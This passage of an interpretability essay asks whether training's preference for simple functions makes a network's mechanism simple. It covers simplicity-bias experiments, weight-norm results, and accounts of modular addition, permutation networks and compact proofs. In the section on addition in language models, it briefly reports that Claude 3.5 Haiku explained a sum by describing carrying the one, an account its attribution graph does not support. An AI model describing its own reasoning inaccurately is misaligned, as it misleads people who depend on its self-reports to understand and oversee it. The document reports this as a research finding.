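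In the 18-of-20 example too, the hypothesis with the lower marginal likelihood can predict new data better. The wide prior of $H_2$ put it behind $H_1$ by 4 to 1, but after learning from the 20 interventions, $H_2$ predicts a success rate of 0.86. If the true rate is 0.9, this prediction loses slightly less on average than the fixed 0.95 of $H_1$, 0.478 bits per new intervention compared with 0.499. $H_2$ fell behind mainly on the first few interventions, when its predictions still depended heavily on the wide prior. Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out such early terms, and call the result the conditional marginal likelihood. If there was one failure in each half of the experiment and we score only the second half, the lead of $H_1$ drops from 4 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1.

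They also show that maximising the marginal likelihood does not protect against overfitting. A model whose prior is concentrated on the one setting that fits the training data has an Occam factor near 1, so its marginal likelihood is very high however badly it predicts anything else. The same problem arises when someone adjusts an explanation until it matches a set of interventions. The finished explanation has no free parameters left, so its marginal likelihood on those interventions equals its best fit.

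For fixed hypotheses, however, Lotfi and colleagues defend the marginal likelihood. They don't consider its dependence on the prior a flaw, because the prior is part of what one is testing. Their example is the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an unseen planet, debris, or a change to Newton's law. Each of these explanations could have fit many other orbits, but general relativity could not, so it gave the observed orbit a higher marginal likelihood, as Jefferys and Berger calculated in 1991. Rival accounts of a network could also be fixed hypotheses if researchers wrote them down, with their maps and error rates, before running the interventions that compare them.

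## Does training favour simple functions, and does that make the mechanism simple?

In the XOR comparison, the prior odds far outweighed the evidence, and those odds came from a code that the researcher chose. A fact about networks would be a better basis for them. If training tends to produce simple solutions, a short account of a trained network has higher prior odds, regardless of what people find easy to read. Experiments do show that training favours simple functions, but a function here is only the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, not the way the network gets from one to the other.

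### Drawing weights at random

The bias towards simple functions appears even in a single unit that outputs "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible functions of the two inputs. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, we can use geometry to calculate the exact probability of each function.

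| Function | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% |
| Always no | 27.7% |
| Yes if the first input is 1 | 4.8% |
| Yes if both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| XOR | 0% |

If all functions were equally likely, each would have 6.25%. The constant functions come up so often because a large $b$ fixes the answer for a wide range of values of the other two weights. (XOR is absent for a different reason, which is that one such unit cannot compute it.)

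Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled up to 10 billion sets of weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, and counted how often each function came up. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, and the team checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They scored each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a binary string and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is low for strings that repeat earlier patterns. All the functions that came up often had low complexity.

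The function at rank $r$ had a probability of about $1/(89r)$, so the most common function made up about 1% of all draws. If this law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws can directly show only about ten of them. The choice of weight distribution made little difference. Other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

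The result fits a general bound for maps from inputs to outputs, here from weights to functions:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program for it), and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The theory behind the bound doesn't prove that a given map is biased, only that any bias will take this form. It also requires the map to be redundant, so that many settings of the weights lead to the same function.

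Training doesn't draw weights at random, so this matters only if trained networks show the same preference. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often two training algorithms found particular functions with how often random sampling would find them if it were restricted to functions that fit the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. Several other algorithms, including plain stochastic gradient descent, never fitted that training data perfectly, so the comparison covers only the two that did.

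### Separating the bias from the data

A network might generalise well because of some other property that accompanies its bias towards simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias while keeping the task the same. They replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in a ten-layer network, then weakened the bias by increasing the spread $\sigma_w$ of the random initial weights from 1 to 8.

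They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors on them, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than guessing on the rest. The strongly biased network generalised far better than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

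The team estimated that even the weakly biased network's simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This isn't enough to make the network likely to land on a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each function's probability falls like $2^{-K}$, the two trends cancel, and the network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If the probability falls only like $2^{-0.8K}$, functions 100 bits more complex are together $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable. Mingard and colleagues found an almost flat distribution over complexity at $\sigma_w = 1$, and a distribution heavily weighted towards complex functions at $\sigma_w = 8$.

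Even the strong bias doesn't make a randomly chosen network likely to be simple. It keeps the far more numerous complex functions from crowding out the simple ones, and fitting the training data then rules out most of the complex ones. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For 10% errors and 64 examples, that is about 0.1%. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this factor by the measured prior to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. The prediction matched the main trends for several targets and training-set sizes. This matters because a wider spread of initial weights may also alter how training proceeds, and comparing the two networks alone couldn't rule that out.

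On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a wider spread of initial weights also led to worse generalisation. This evidence is weaker because those networks are too large for the same calculation. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why networks generalise at all, and suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training itself adds.

A preference for simple functions can also lead training to the wrong function. In the Boolean experiments, the strongly biased network most often settled on a function simpler than the target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial cue that works on the training data and similar test data but fails elsewhere. The paper uses a deliberately small network to find such cues in a dataset. Suppose a classifier tells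 cows from camels by whether the background is green or sandy. The short explanation "it looks at the background" describes the classifier correctly, even though the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a cow. Shortcuts are a problem for people who use a network, but they don't count against preferring short explanations of it.

### Two accounts of one function

The prior odds of a mechanism $M$ depend on the function $f$ it computes and on how often training reaches that function by that mechanism. If two accounts both reproduce all the network's outputs, they describe the same function, and the odds between them are

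$$\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = \frac{P(f)\,P(M_1 \mid f)}{P(f)\,P(M_2 \mid f)} = \frac{P(M_1 \mid f)}{P(M_2 \mid f)}$$

The Boolean experiments measured $P(f)$, which cancels when we compare circuits or algorithms that match the network's outputs equally well. The bias towards simple functions therefore makes no difference to the choice between them.

If training favours simple functions, then when two accounts agree on the tested inputs but differ on others, the one that extends to the untested inputs more simply is more likely to be right. But a researcher who knows where the accounts differ can usually run the network on one of those inputs to check.

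For the bias to favour the simpler mechanism, we need a further premise, which is that among the weight settings that compute the same function, training prefers those whose steps have a short description. Random sampling doesn't seem to supply it. Take the four-unit XOR network again and let each of its two routes have its own strength:

$$\text{output} = p\,(h_1 + h_2) + q\,(h_3 - 2h_4)$$

For inputs with exactly one 1, the output is $p + q$, and for the others it is 0. If an output above one half counts as a 1, the network computes XOR whenever $p + q$ is above one half. Suppose we draw $p$ and $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the 7 in 8 networks that compute XOR.

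| Which route is enough by itself | Share of these networks |
|---|---|
| Only "lone 1" | 2/7 |
| Only "at least one, but not both" | 2/7 |
| Either one | 2/7 |
| Neither, so the network needs both | 1/7 |

All these networks compute the same simple function, and both routes contribute to the output in practically all of them, because the probability of drawing a strength of exactly zero is zero. An account that names only one route is incomplete for every row, and for the last row it also predicts the wrong answers.

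The redundancy that the bound requires supports the same conclusion. A simple function is probable because a large share of the weight settings compute it. Some of these settings differ only trivially, for example in weights that can take almost any value without affecting the output, but others may compute the function in different ways. Simple functions could therefore have more possible mechanisms than complex ones.

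### Small weights and short programs

Most large networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so training favours networks with small weights over others that fit the data. Weight decay acts directly on the weights, so it could favour one of two mechanisms that compute the same function.

In the XOR network, minimising the sum of squared weights selects the lone-1 route and removes its rival. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. When the two sides are balanced to make the unit's sum of squared weights as small as possible, that sum is twice the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight. With the output scaled to be exactly 1 or 0, and counting the constant −1 as a weight, the total is 5.7 for the lone-1 route, 9.8 for its rival and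 7.7 for an even mixture. The lone-1 algorithm was the shorter of the two when the basic operations were "or" and "but not", but the longer when they were "and", "or" and "not".

Weight decay doesn't remove every redundancy, though. The sum of squared weights is the same whether a network copies an input through one unit at full strength or through two units at half strength each. Like counting parts, weight decay doesn't break ties between exact duplicates.

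Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a general link between small weights and short programs. The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again and can keep extending their working memory. Their weights can take only whole multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, up to a maximum. For a computable function $f$ that gives an output for every input, let $W_p(f)$ be the smallest total that any such network computing $f$ can have when we add up the sizes of its weights, each raised to the power $p$. (With $p = 2$, this is the sum of squares.) Musat shows that

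$$\frac{W_p(f)\,\log_2 K(f)}{\delta^p\,K(f)} \to 1$$

as $K(f)$ grows without limit. If every weight is either 0 or $\delta$, dividing the total by $\delta^p$ simply counts the nonzero weights, so the smallest network for a very complex function has about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$ of them.

The proof turns a network with $N$ nonzero weights into a program by listing the positions of those weights. Each position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the program has about $N\log_2 N$ bits. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of one large matrix. A small fixed circuit reads the pattern back into the working memory, and the rest of the network simulates a universal computer that runs the program.

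Programs of ordinary size are far from the limit. For a program of a million bits, $K/\log_2 K$ is about 50,000, but with the matrix size that Musat chooses, the pattern needs about 375,000 nonzero weights. At a billion bits, the construction still uses about three times the limiting number. A better construction might come closer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. The theorem compares only the smallest possible weights with the shortest possible program, so it leaves open whether training reaches such weights, as Musat acknowledges. Musat also gives a partial negative answer to whether random sampling that favours small weights would favour short programs in this architecture. With independently drawn weights and ever larger networks, either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare or almost all networks never produce any output.

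Even in the proof's ideal network, the steps the network takes are very different from the short program it runs. Nearly all its weights store bits, and the operations it repeats are those of an interpreter. A researcher who traced its activations would find a tape, a reading position and a table of rules. The algorithm written in the stored bits would correctly describe the network at a higher level, but only for someone who also had a map from the tape to the algorithm's variables.

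Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program of a few lines can test whether a number is prime by trying every smaller divisor in turn. A network with ten layers takes only ten steps for each output, however large the number. It would have to test many divisors in parallel or rely on some other pattern, so the shortest program would poorly describe how it works. Musat mentions a related 2025 result by Jacot, which connects the smallest weights of a network without loops to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates its function. Circuit size counts operations, so it comes closer to the size of a mechanism. But this result also compares two minima, and several different circuits can share the smallest size.

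### What happens to the weights during training

Yang and colleagues measured the complexity of the weights that training produces, using the regret of a prequential code, which counts the bits spent on learning. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference in performance between training data and new data. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of 0.25 or less. On a harder dataset with 99 networks, the regret again tracked the gap, except for three networks that had barely learned the training data.

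They also prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, if the network fits its labels in a way that meets a certain condition. They could not check this condition directly. The description length comes from a code that gives short codewords to weights that the training procedure often produces. If a procedure always produced the same complicated weights regardless of the labels, describing those weights would take zero bits. The description length therefore measures how much the weights depend on the labels, and it can be low even when the mechanism is complicated.

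Measures computed directly from the weight matrices avoid this difficulty. One is the Block Decomposition Method (BDM), which Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*. It cuts a matrix into small blocks and looks up the complexity of each in a table. To make the table, researchers run vast numbers of tiny programs (there are 27 trillion of the size they commonly use) and record how often each block comes out, treating frequent blocks as simple. BDM counts a repeated block's complexity only once, then adds the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. Sakabe and colleagues point out that BDM adds the full complexity of each block even when two are closely related, such as a block and its mirror image, and so overestimates the complexity of some matrices.

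*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) applies BDM to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to get new examples right. The complexity of the weights fell sharply at that point. It stayed high when the network was trained on random labels, and it returned to its maximum when the researchers shuffled the weights of the network that had just grokked. Shuffling does not change the sizes of the weights, so the drop reflects how they are arranged. Simpler measures, such as the effective rank of the matrices, fell at about the same time.

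*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different measure, QuBD. The complexity of the weights tracked generalisation, falling during training and rising again once a network began to overfit. The paper finds that QuBD tracks learning more closely than BDM or an ordinary file compressor does.

These results are more relevant to mechanisms than the Boolean experiments, because the weights determine every step. But random initial weights are almost incompressible, so any structure that training adds will lower their complexity, and the trained weights can still need a long description. The decomposition of a small language model by Bushnaq and colleagues gives some idea of how long, since its components together contained roughly as many numbers as the original matrices. The BDM estimate can also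 change when the hidden units are reordered along with their weights, because this moves the rows of a matrix into different blocks, even though the computation stays the same.

A network that has learned to generalise can lose that ability with longer training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes this fall in test accuracy as "anti-grokking". It occurred in a feed-forward network, notably when trained without weight decay, and in a second model. Some weight matrices developed irregularities, and sometimes their rank collapsed. A matrix of lower rank is simpler by one common measure, yet here it accompanied worse performance.

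### Wider networks, same functions, more mechanisms

Changing the size of a network shows most clearly that a network can compute a simple function without having a simple mechanism. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can compute every function, adding parameters should barely change how probable each one is. Mingard and colleagues found that results from a network with 40 units per layer closely matched a calculation for infinitely wide networks. The preference for simple functions therefore seems to be about the same in small and large networks.

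A network that learns a simple function does not necessarily have few parts. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks for logic gates, the number of valid explanations rose steeply, although the gates were no more complex. Longer training didn't remove the competing explanations either, though it should have if training steadily moved networks towards one short mechanism.

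Language models may have less room for redundant mechanisms than these tiny networks because their weights must support many more tasks, but GPT-2 small still has some, such as its backup heads.

None of these studies measured $P(M \mid f)$ directly. A researcher could do so by training thousands of small networks from different starting points, keeping those that compute exactly the same function, and using interventions to sort them by the algorithm they use. If shorter algorithms appeared more often than expected from their share of random weight settings, under several reasonable measures of length, there would be reason to consider a shorter explanation more likely, even among explanations that match every output. Repeating the experiment with and without weight decay would show whether the pressure towards small weights is responsible.

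## Where a mechanism has been worked out, was the simpler account right?

For a few tasks, mostly small arithmetic problems, researchers have studied a network closely enough to check an early, simple account against a later one. The early account usually described something real in the network but left out some of the network's steps. Tests of outputs alone could miss the gap or even favour the wrong account.

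### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 with modulus 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that the transformer turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

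With modulus 12, each number sits 30° further round a circle than the last, so 8 is at 240° and 6 at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, where 2 sits. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the identity

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p$$

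where $p$ is the modulus and the frequency $k$ is the number of places from one number to the next. For 8 + 6 with $k=1$, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

With modulus 113, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to separate them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so only the right answer gets the top score on all of them. This network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

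The account is short and fits the outputs well. Five cosines with five fitted strengths explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything else from its outputs lowered the loss by 70%. A description that does the task better than the network isn't an exact description of it, though the improvement is often read as confirmation. The account also describes what enters and leaves the MLP block, but not how the ReLU units turn one into the other.

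### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with modulus 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers the same weight. Attention can then only add its inputs, but the clock algorithm needs to multiply them. These networks still learned modular addition and still placed the numbers on circles.

They did it by averaging the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°. The pair 1 and 1 also sums to 2, and its midpoint is at 30°, in exactly the opposite direction. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on the line through these two points. The network only has to find the line, and doubling the angle does that, since twice 210° and twice 30° are both 60° on the circle. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, hence the name. The score is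 now

$$\left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 8 and 2, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores zero. The same happens with 9 and 3, although their sum is different.

Two tests distinguished the algorithms. Averaging treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so a small change to either number's embedding (the vector that represents it) should affect the scores in the same way. This symmetry was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

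The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't make the algorithm more complicated for a network. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, each of which two ReLU units can compute. In the earlier XOR example, which algorithm was shorter depended on the choice of basic operations, and nothing favoured either choice. Here there is a reason to prefer one set of operations, because a network has some and lacks others. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the attention from fixed to ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

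### When the wrong formula fits better

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) returned to networks with fixed attention and fitted both formulas to the complete outputs, without isolating a circle. This time the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%.

We can convert these figures into bits by treating the errors as Gaussian noise and each of the $59^3$ scores as a separate data point. The clock formula describes the complete outputs in about 290,000 fewer bits than the pizza formula. On a single circle in the network of Zhong and colleagues, the pizza formula's description is shorter by about 500,000 bits. Both totals are inflated because many of the scores are related. The extra factor takes perhaps a few dozen bits to state, which is negligible by comparison. Which formula gives the shorter description therefore depends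 almost entirely on which outputs the researcher chooses to describe.

Yip and colleagues found the reason in a weaker signal. Most units also respond to a wave of twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency on the 12-hour clock moves both 8 and 2 to 120°, so pairs that were opposite now coincide. The signal adds a multiple of

$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which helps the right answer most where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Suppose the correction is three eighths as strong as the main term. The table shows what then multiplies $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ in the total score.

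| Difference between the numbers | Pizza alone | Pizza with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

With the correction, the multiplier varies much less, so the scores look more like those of a clock. On average over all angles, the clock formula should then explain 99% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

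Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles, but thought they mattered little because the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so a correction can change the scores a good deal without affecting it. The clock formula is wrong about the steps of the computation, because these networks never multiply their inputs. But it is the shorter of the two formulas and fits the complete outputs better, so a researcher who compared only formulas and outputs would have picked it.

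### One template for several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular sum into several smaller ones. With modulus 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so the sum is 2 modulo 12.

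With modulus 12, a circle with frequency 4 places 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the same point, so it keeps only the remainder after division by 3. Prime moduli such as 59 have no such exact groups, but a unit can still respond to an approximate one. With modulus 11 and frequency 4, a unit centred on 0 is active for 5, 8, 0, 3 and 6, which are consecutive if we count in threes modulo 11. Each frequency rules out some of the answers, and the frequencies together leave only one.

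McCracken and colleagues prove that a few random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the others. By their formula, six frequencies with modulus 113 have at least a 90% chance of separating it from every other answer by more than a tenth of its score. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When they replaced the inputs of individual units with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training settings.

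The template covers more networks than either earlier account but gives less detail about each one. It doesn't specify whether a network multiplies its inputs or averages them, which Zhong and colleagues had established. Stating the template once saves bits when describing a thousand networks, but a description of a single network still has to include the missing details, so it ends up no shorter than before.

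*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further and hypothesizes that these networks all approximate one geometric map, which takes two points on circles to the point at the sum of their angles, and that they differ only in the intermediate steps. That may well be right, but the map is modular addition written in angles, so we would also expect networks that ran different algorithms for modular addition to share it and differ in the steps between. The number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm.

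For modular multiplication, the simpler account was right, but it came after evidence for a more complicated one. The networks' weights seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier mechanism than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the kind of wave used to describe the weights. With modulus 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get $3^5$, which is 5 with modulus 7. A wave with a single frequency in the exponents uses all six non-zero frequencies equally strongly when we write it as ordinary waves. When we describe the network's embedding by exponents, it needs only a few waves, and the algorithm is a clock, as it is for addition. Researchers who counted ordinary frequencies would have rejected the right account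 as too complicated.

### Multiplying permutations

The next case uses permutations instead of numbers. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row always amounts to one of the 120. The network is given two permutations and has to name the one they combine to make. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that the test contains only new combinations of permutations seen in training, so the network can pass only by learning the rule.

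*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock account. A permutation, like a rotation, can be written as a matrix in several ways, which mathematicians call representations. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two input permutations and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. In the simplest version, it carries out both permutations, undoes the candidate, and counts how many of the five objects are back in place, and only the correct candidate puts all five back.

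Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found units tied to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. One such coset is the set of all 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 3. A unit's two inputs cancel when the result belongs to its coset. Otherwise the unit can switch on and lower the scores of the candidate answers in that coset. They warned that more than one theory can fit such observations, and this turned out to be true of their own observations.

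Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found what both accounts had missed. In one typical circuit, each of the five places has a number, $t_1$ to $t_5$, and there is one unit for each combination of an object and a final place, 25 in all. Say that permutation $y$ comes first and $x$ second. The unit for object $a$ and final place $b$ computes

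$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i - t_j)$$

where $j$ is the place to which $y$ moves $a$, and $i$ is the place from which $x$ moves an object to $b$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same, the combined permutation moves $a$ to $b$ and the unit is off. If the unit is on, the combined permutation doesn't do this, and the unit lowers the score of every candidate that does.

The right answer is never penalised, while every wrong candidate is penalised if the five numbers all differ. A wrong candidate's differences $t_i - t_j$ add up to zero over the five objects, so at least one must be positive. A candidate that is wrong only because it swaps two objects loses by the gap between two of the numbers.

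This works only if all 25 units use the same five numbers. If each unit had its own five, every unit would still fit the coset account, but two units that should catch the same wrong answer could both be off, leaving it tied with the right one. The coset account therefore leaves 125 numbers to specify, while the fuller account leaves five. At 8 bits each, that is 1,000 bits versus 40. The better account takes more words to state, but it is much shorter once we include the numbers needed to specify the network.

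The same study has some evidence on whether training favours smaller mechanisms. Two of the representations use matrices of the same size, yet Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one far more often. Wu and colleagues note that a complete circuit for the common one needs 25 units, while the other needs 100. Across the representations, how often networks learned each one tracked the size of the smallest set of vectors its circuit requires, not the size of its matrices. All these circuits implement the same function, so a bias towards simple functions can't by itself explain the pattern. But a circuit with fewer units may be easier to reach from random starting weights, so the pattern doesn't show that training would favour the simpler of two complete mechanisms.

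### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, rather than interventions, to decide between the accounts. Stander and colleagues had run several interventions, and the results fit the coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account cannot hold, the results still pointed to cosets.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A researcher writes a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy. Explanations are scored on the length of the proof (in practice, the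 computation needed to check it) and the tightness of the bound, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

Two extreme verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy, which is true and takes no computation. The other tries every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. A useful explanation must give a better tradeoff between computation and the accuracy bound than the straight line between these two. This resembles a two-part code, except that the explanation's length matters only through the computation needed to check it, and no set rate converts computation into accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* favors the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity directly.

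For the permutations, the verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in that network, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of the 14,400 input pairs on which that margin is larger than the error bound. Under the fuller account, the idealised margin is the same for every pair, so the verifier checks it only once.

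Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting points.

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input tried | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Fuller account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Fuller account, the 55 networks without a known deviation from it | 91.7% | not given separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Most failures had a visible cause. Either the units did not share the same numbers, or some required units were missing. The interventions had not revealed either problem.

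A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weak evidence against it, because someone has to translate the informal account into a program and a clumsy translation loses information. Wu and colleagues concede that the coset account contains real observations and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

The modular addition networks show how large that waste can be. Yip and colleagues explained the missing step, how ReLU units double an angle. Each unit has a preferred direction $\phi$, is on when the midpoint points roughly that way, and raises the scores of answers at angle $2\phi$. The units' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum of the units' outputs approximates the area under a curve, with each unit as one thin rectangle. The actual error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, but the tightest upper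 bound they could prove without trying all the inputs was 48% to 70%. They don't know how to account efficiently for errors that partly cancel across rectangles.

Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle in a different form. Small errors with no pattern occur throughout a network, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) adds a second obstacle: researchers have so far written these proofs by hand. For language models, researchers mostly can't compute the score yet.

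### Addition in language models

Language models also add, though nobody trained them only for that, and here the rival accounts remain unsettled.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models store a number as a point on a helix. The point moves along a line as the number grows and around circles as its digits repeat. The model then adds two numbers with a version of the clock algorithm. To test the helix, they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and wrote its predictions into the model for the other 20%. These predictions worked better than a standard statistical summary of the activations. They stopped working when the order of the numbers was shuffled before fitting, so the helix isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions harmed addition about as much as removing the layer's whole output. On other tasks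 with numbers, the helix left out part of what the model stores.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a "bag of heuristics", a collection of units that each recognise a simple pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. One unit has the labels "result matches 005" and "result between 4 and 6". The three answers it favours most are 5, 005 and 05, but the next are 948 and 891, which fit neither label. An explanation made of many such labels is long, and each label has exceptions.

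Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influence which on a single prompt, show Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59 through parallel pathways. One pathway estimates a total in the low nineties, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the model was asked how it did the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as taught at school. The graph doesn't support that account, although it is the simplest one for a person.

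These three accounts may describe one mechanism in different detail. A helix has a part that tracks a number's size and a part that tracks its last digit, and some heuristics respond to a range of results while others respond to a digit pattern. If the mechanism is the same, the trigonometric account is a short summary of it, and the heuristics are a longer description that includes the irregularities. To tell whether the summary saves more bits than it takes to correct its errors, someone would have to score the accounts on the same model with the same interventions, and nobody appears to have done so.

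### Planting a mechanism

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a known mechanism into a network and checking whether a method recovers it. Suppose, for example, that we build the permutation circuit exactly, with 25 units, and look for the smallest circuit that always ranks the right answer first. Each unit is the only one that penalises a certain wrong answer on certain inputs, so removing any of them creates a tie. Removing more units can't break the tie, because the right answer was never penalised. The smallest circuit is therefore the full 25-unit circuit we planted.

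But if we plant two complete copies that use different representations, the smallest circuit is only one of them, as it was for the two units that copied the same input. The trained networks are more like this case, since Wu and colleagues found several circuits in each.

Existing tests with planted mechanisms mostly measure how much of the mechanism a method finds. None appears to report how often the smallest circuit that passes is the planted one. A benchmark that did would also need to include redundant and untidy mechanisms. People who write networks by hand tend to write compact ones, so without them any rule that prefers short explanations would look better than it should.

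### The cases side by side

| Case | First simple account | What it missed | What exposed the gap | Was the better account shorter, errors included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with fixed attention | Clock | The network averages its inputs, then corrects the weak cases | Gradients, and scores from a single circle | Longer to state; it wins when single circles are among the data |
| Modular multiplication | None, since every frequency seemed necessary | The network adds exponents | A different kind of wave | Yes |
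| Permutations | Matrix multiplication | How ReLU units carry it out | Patterns in the units' weights | Nobody has measured it |
| Permutations | Cosets | The units share one set of numbers | Compact proofs | Yes, because it leaves far fewer numbers open |
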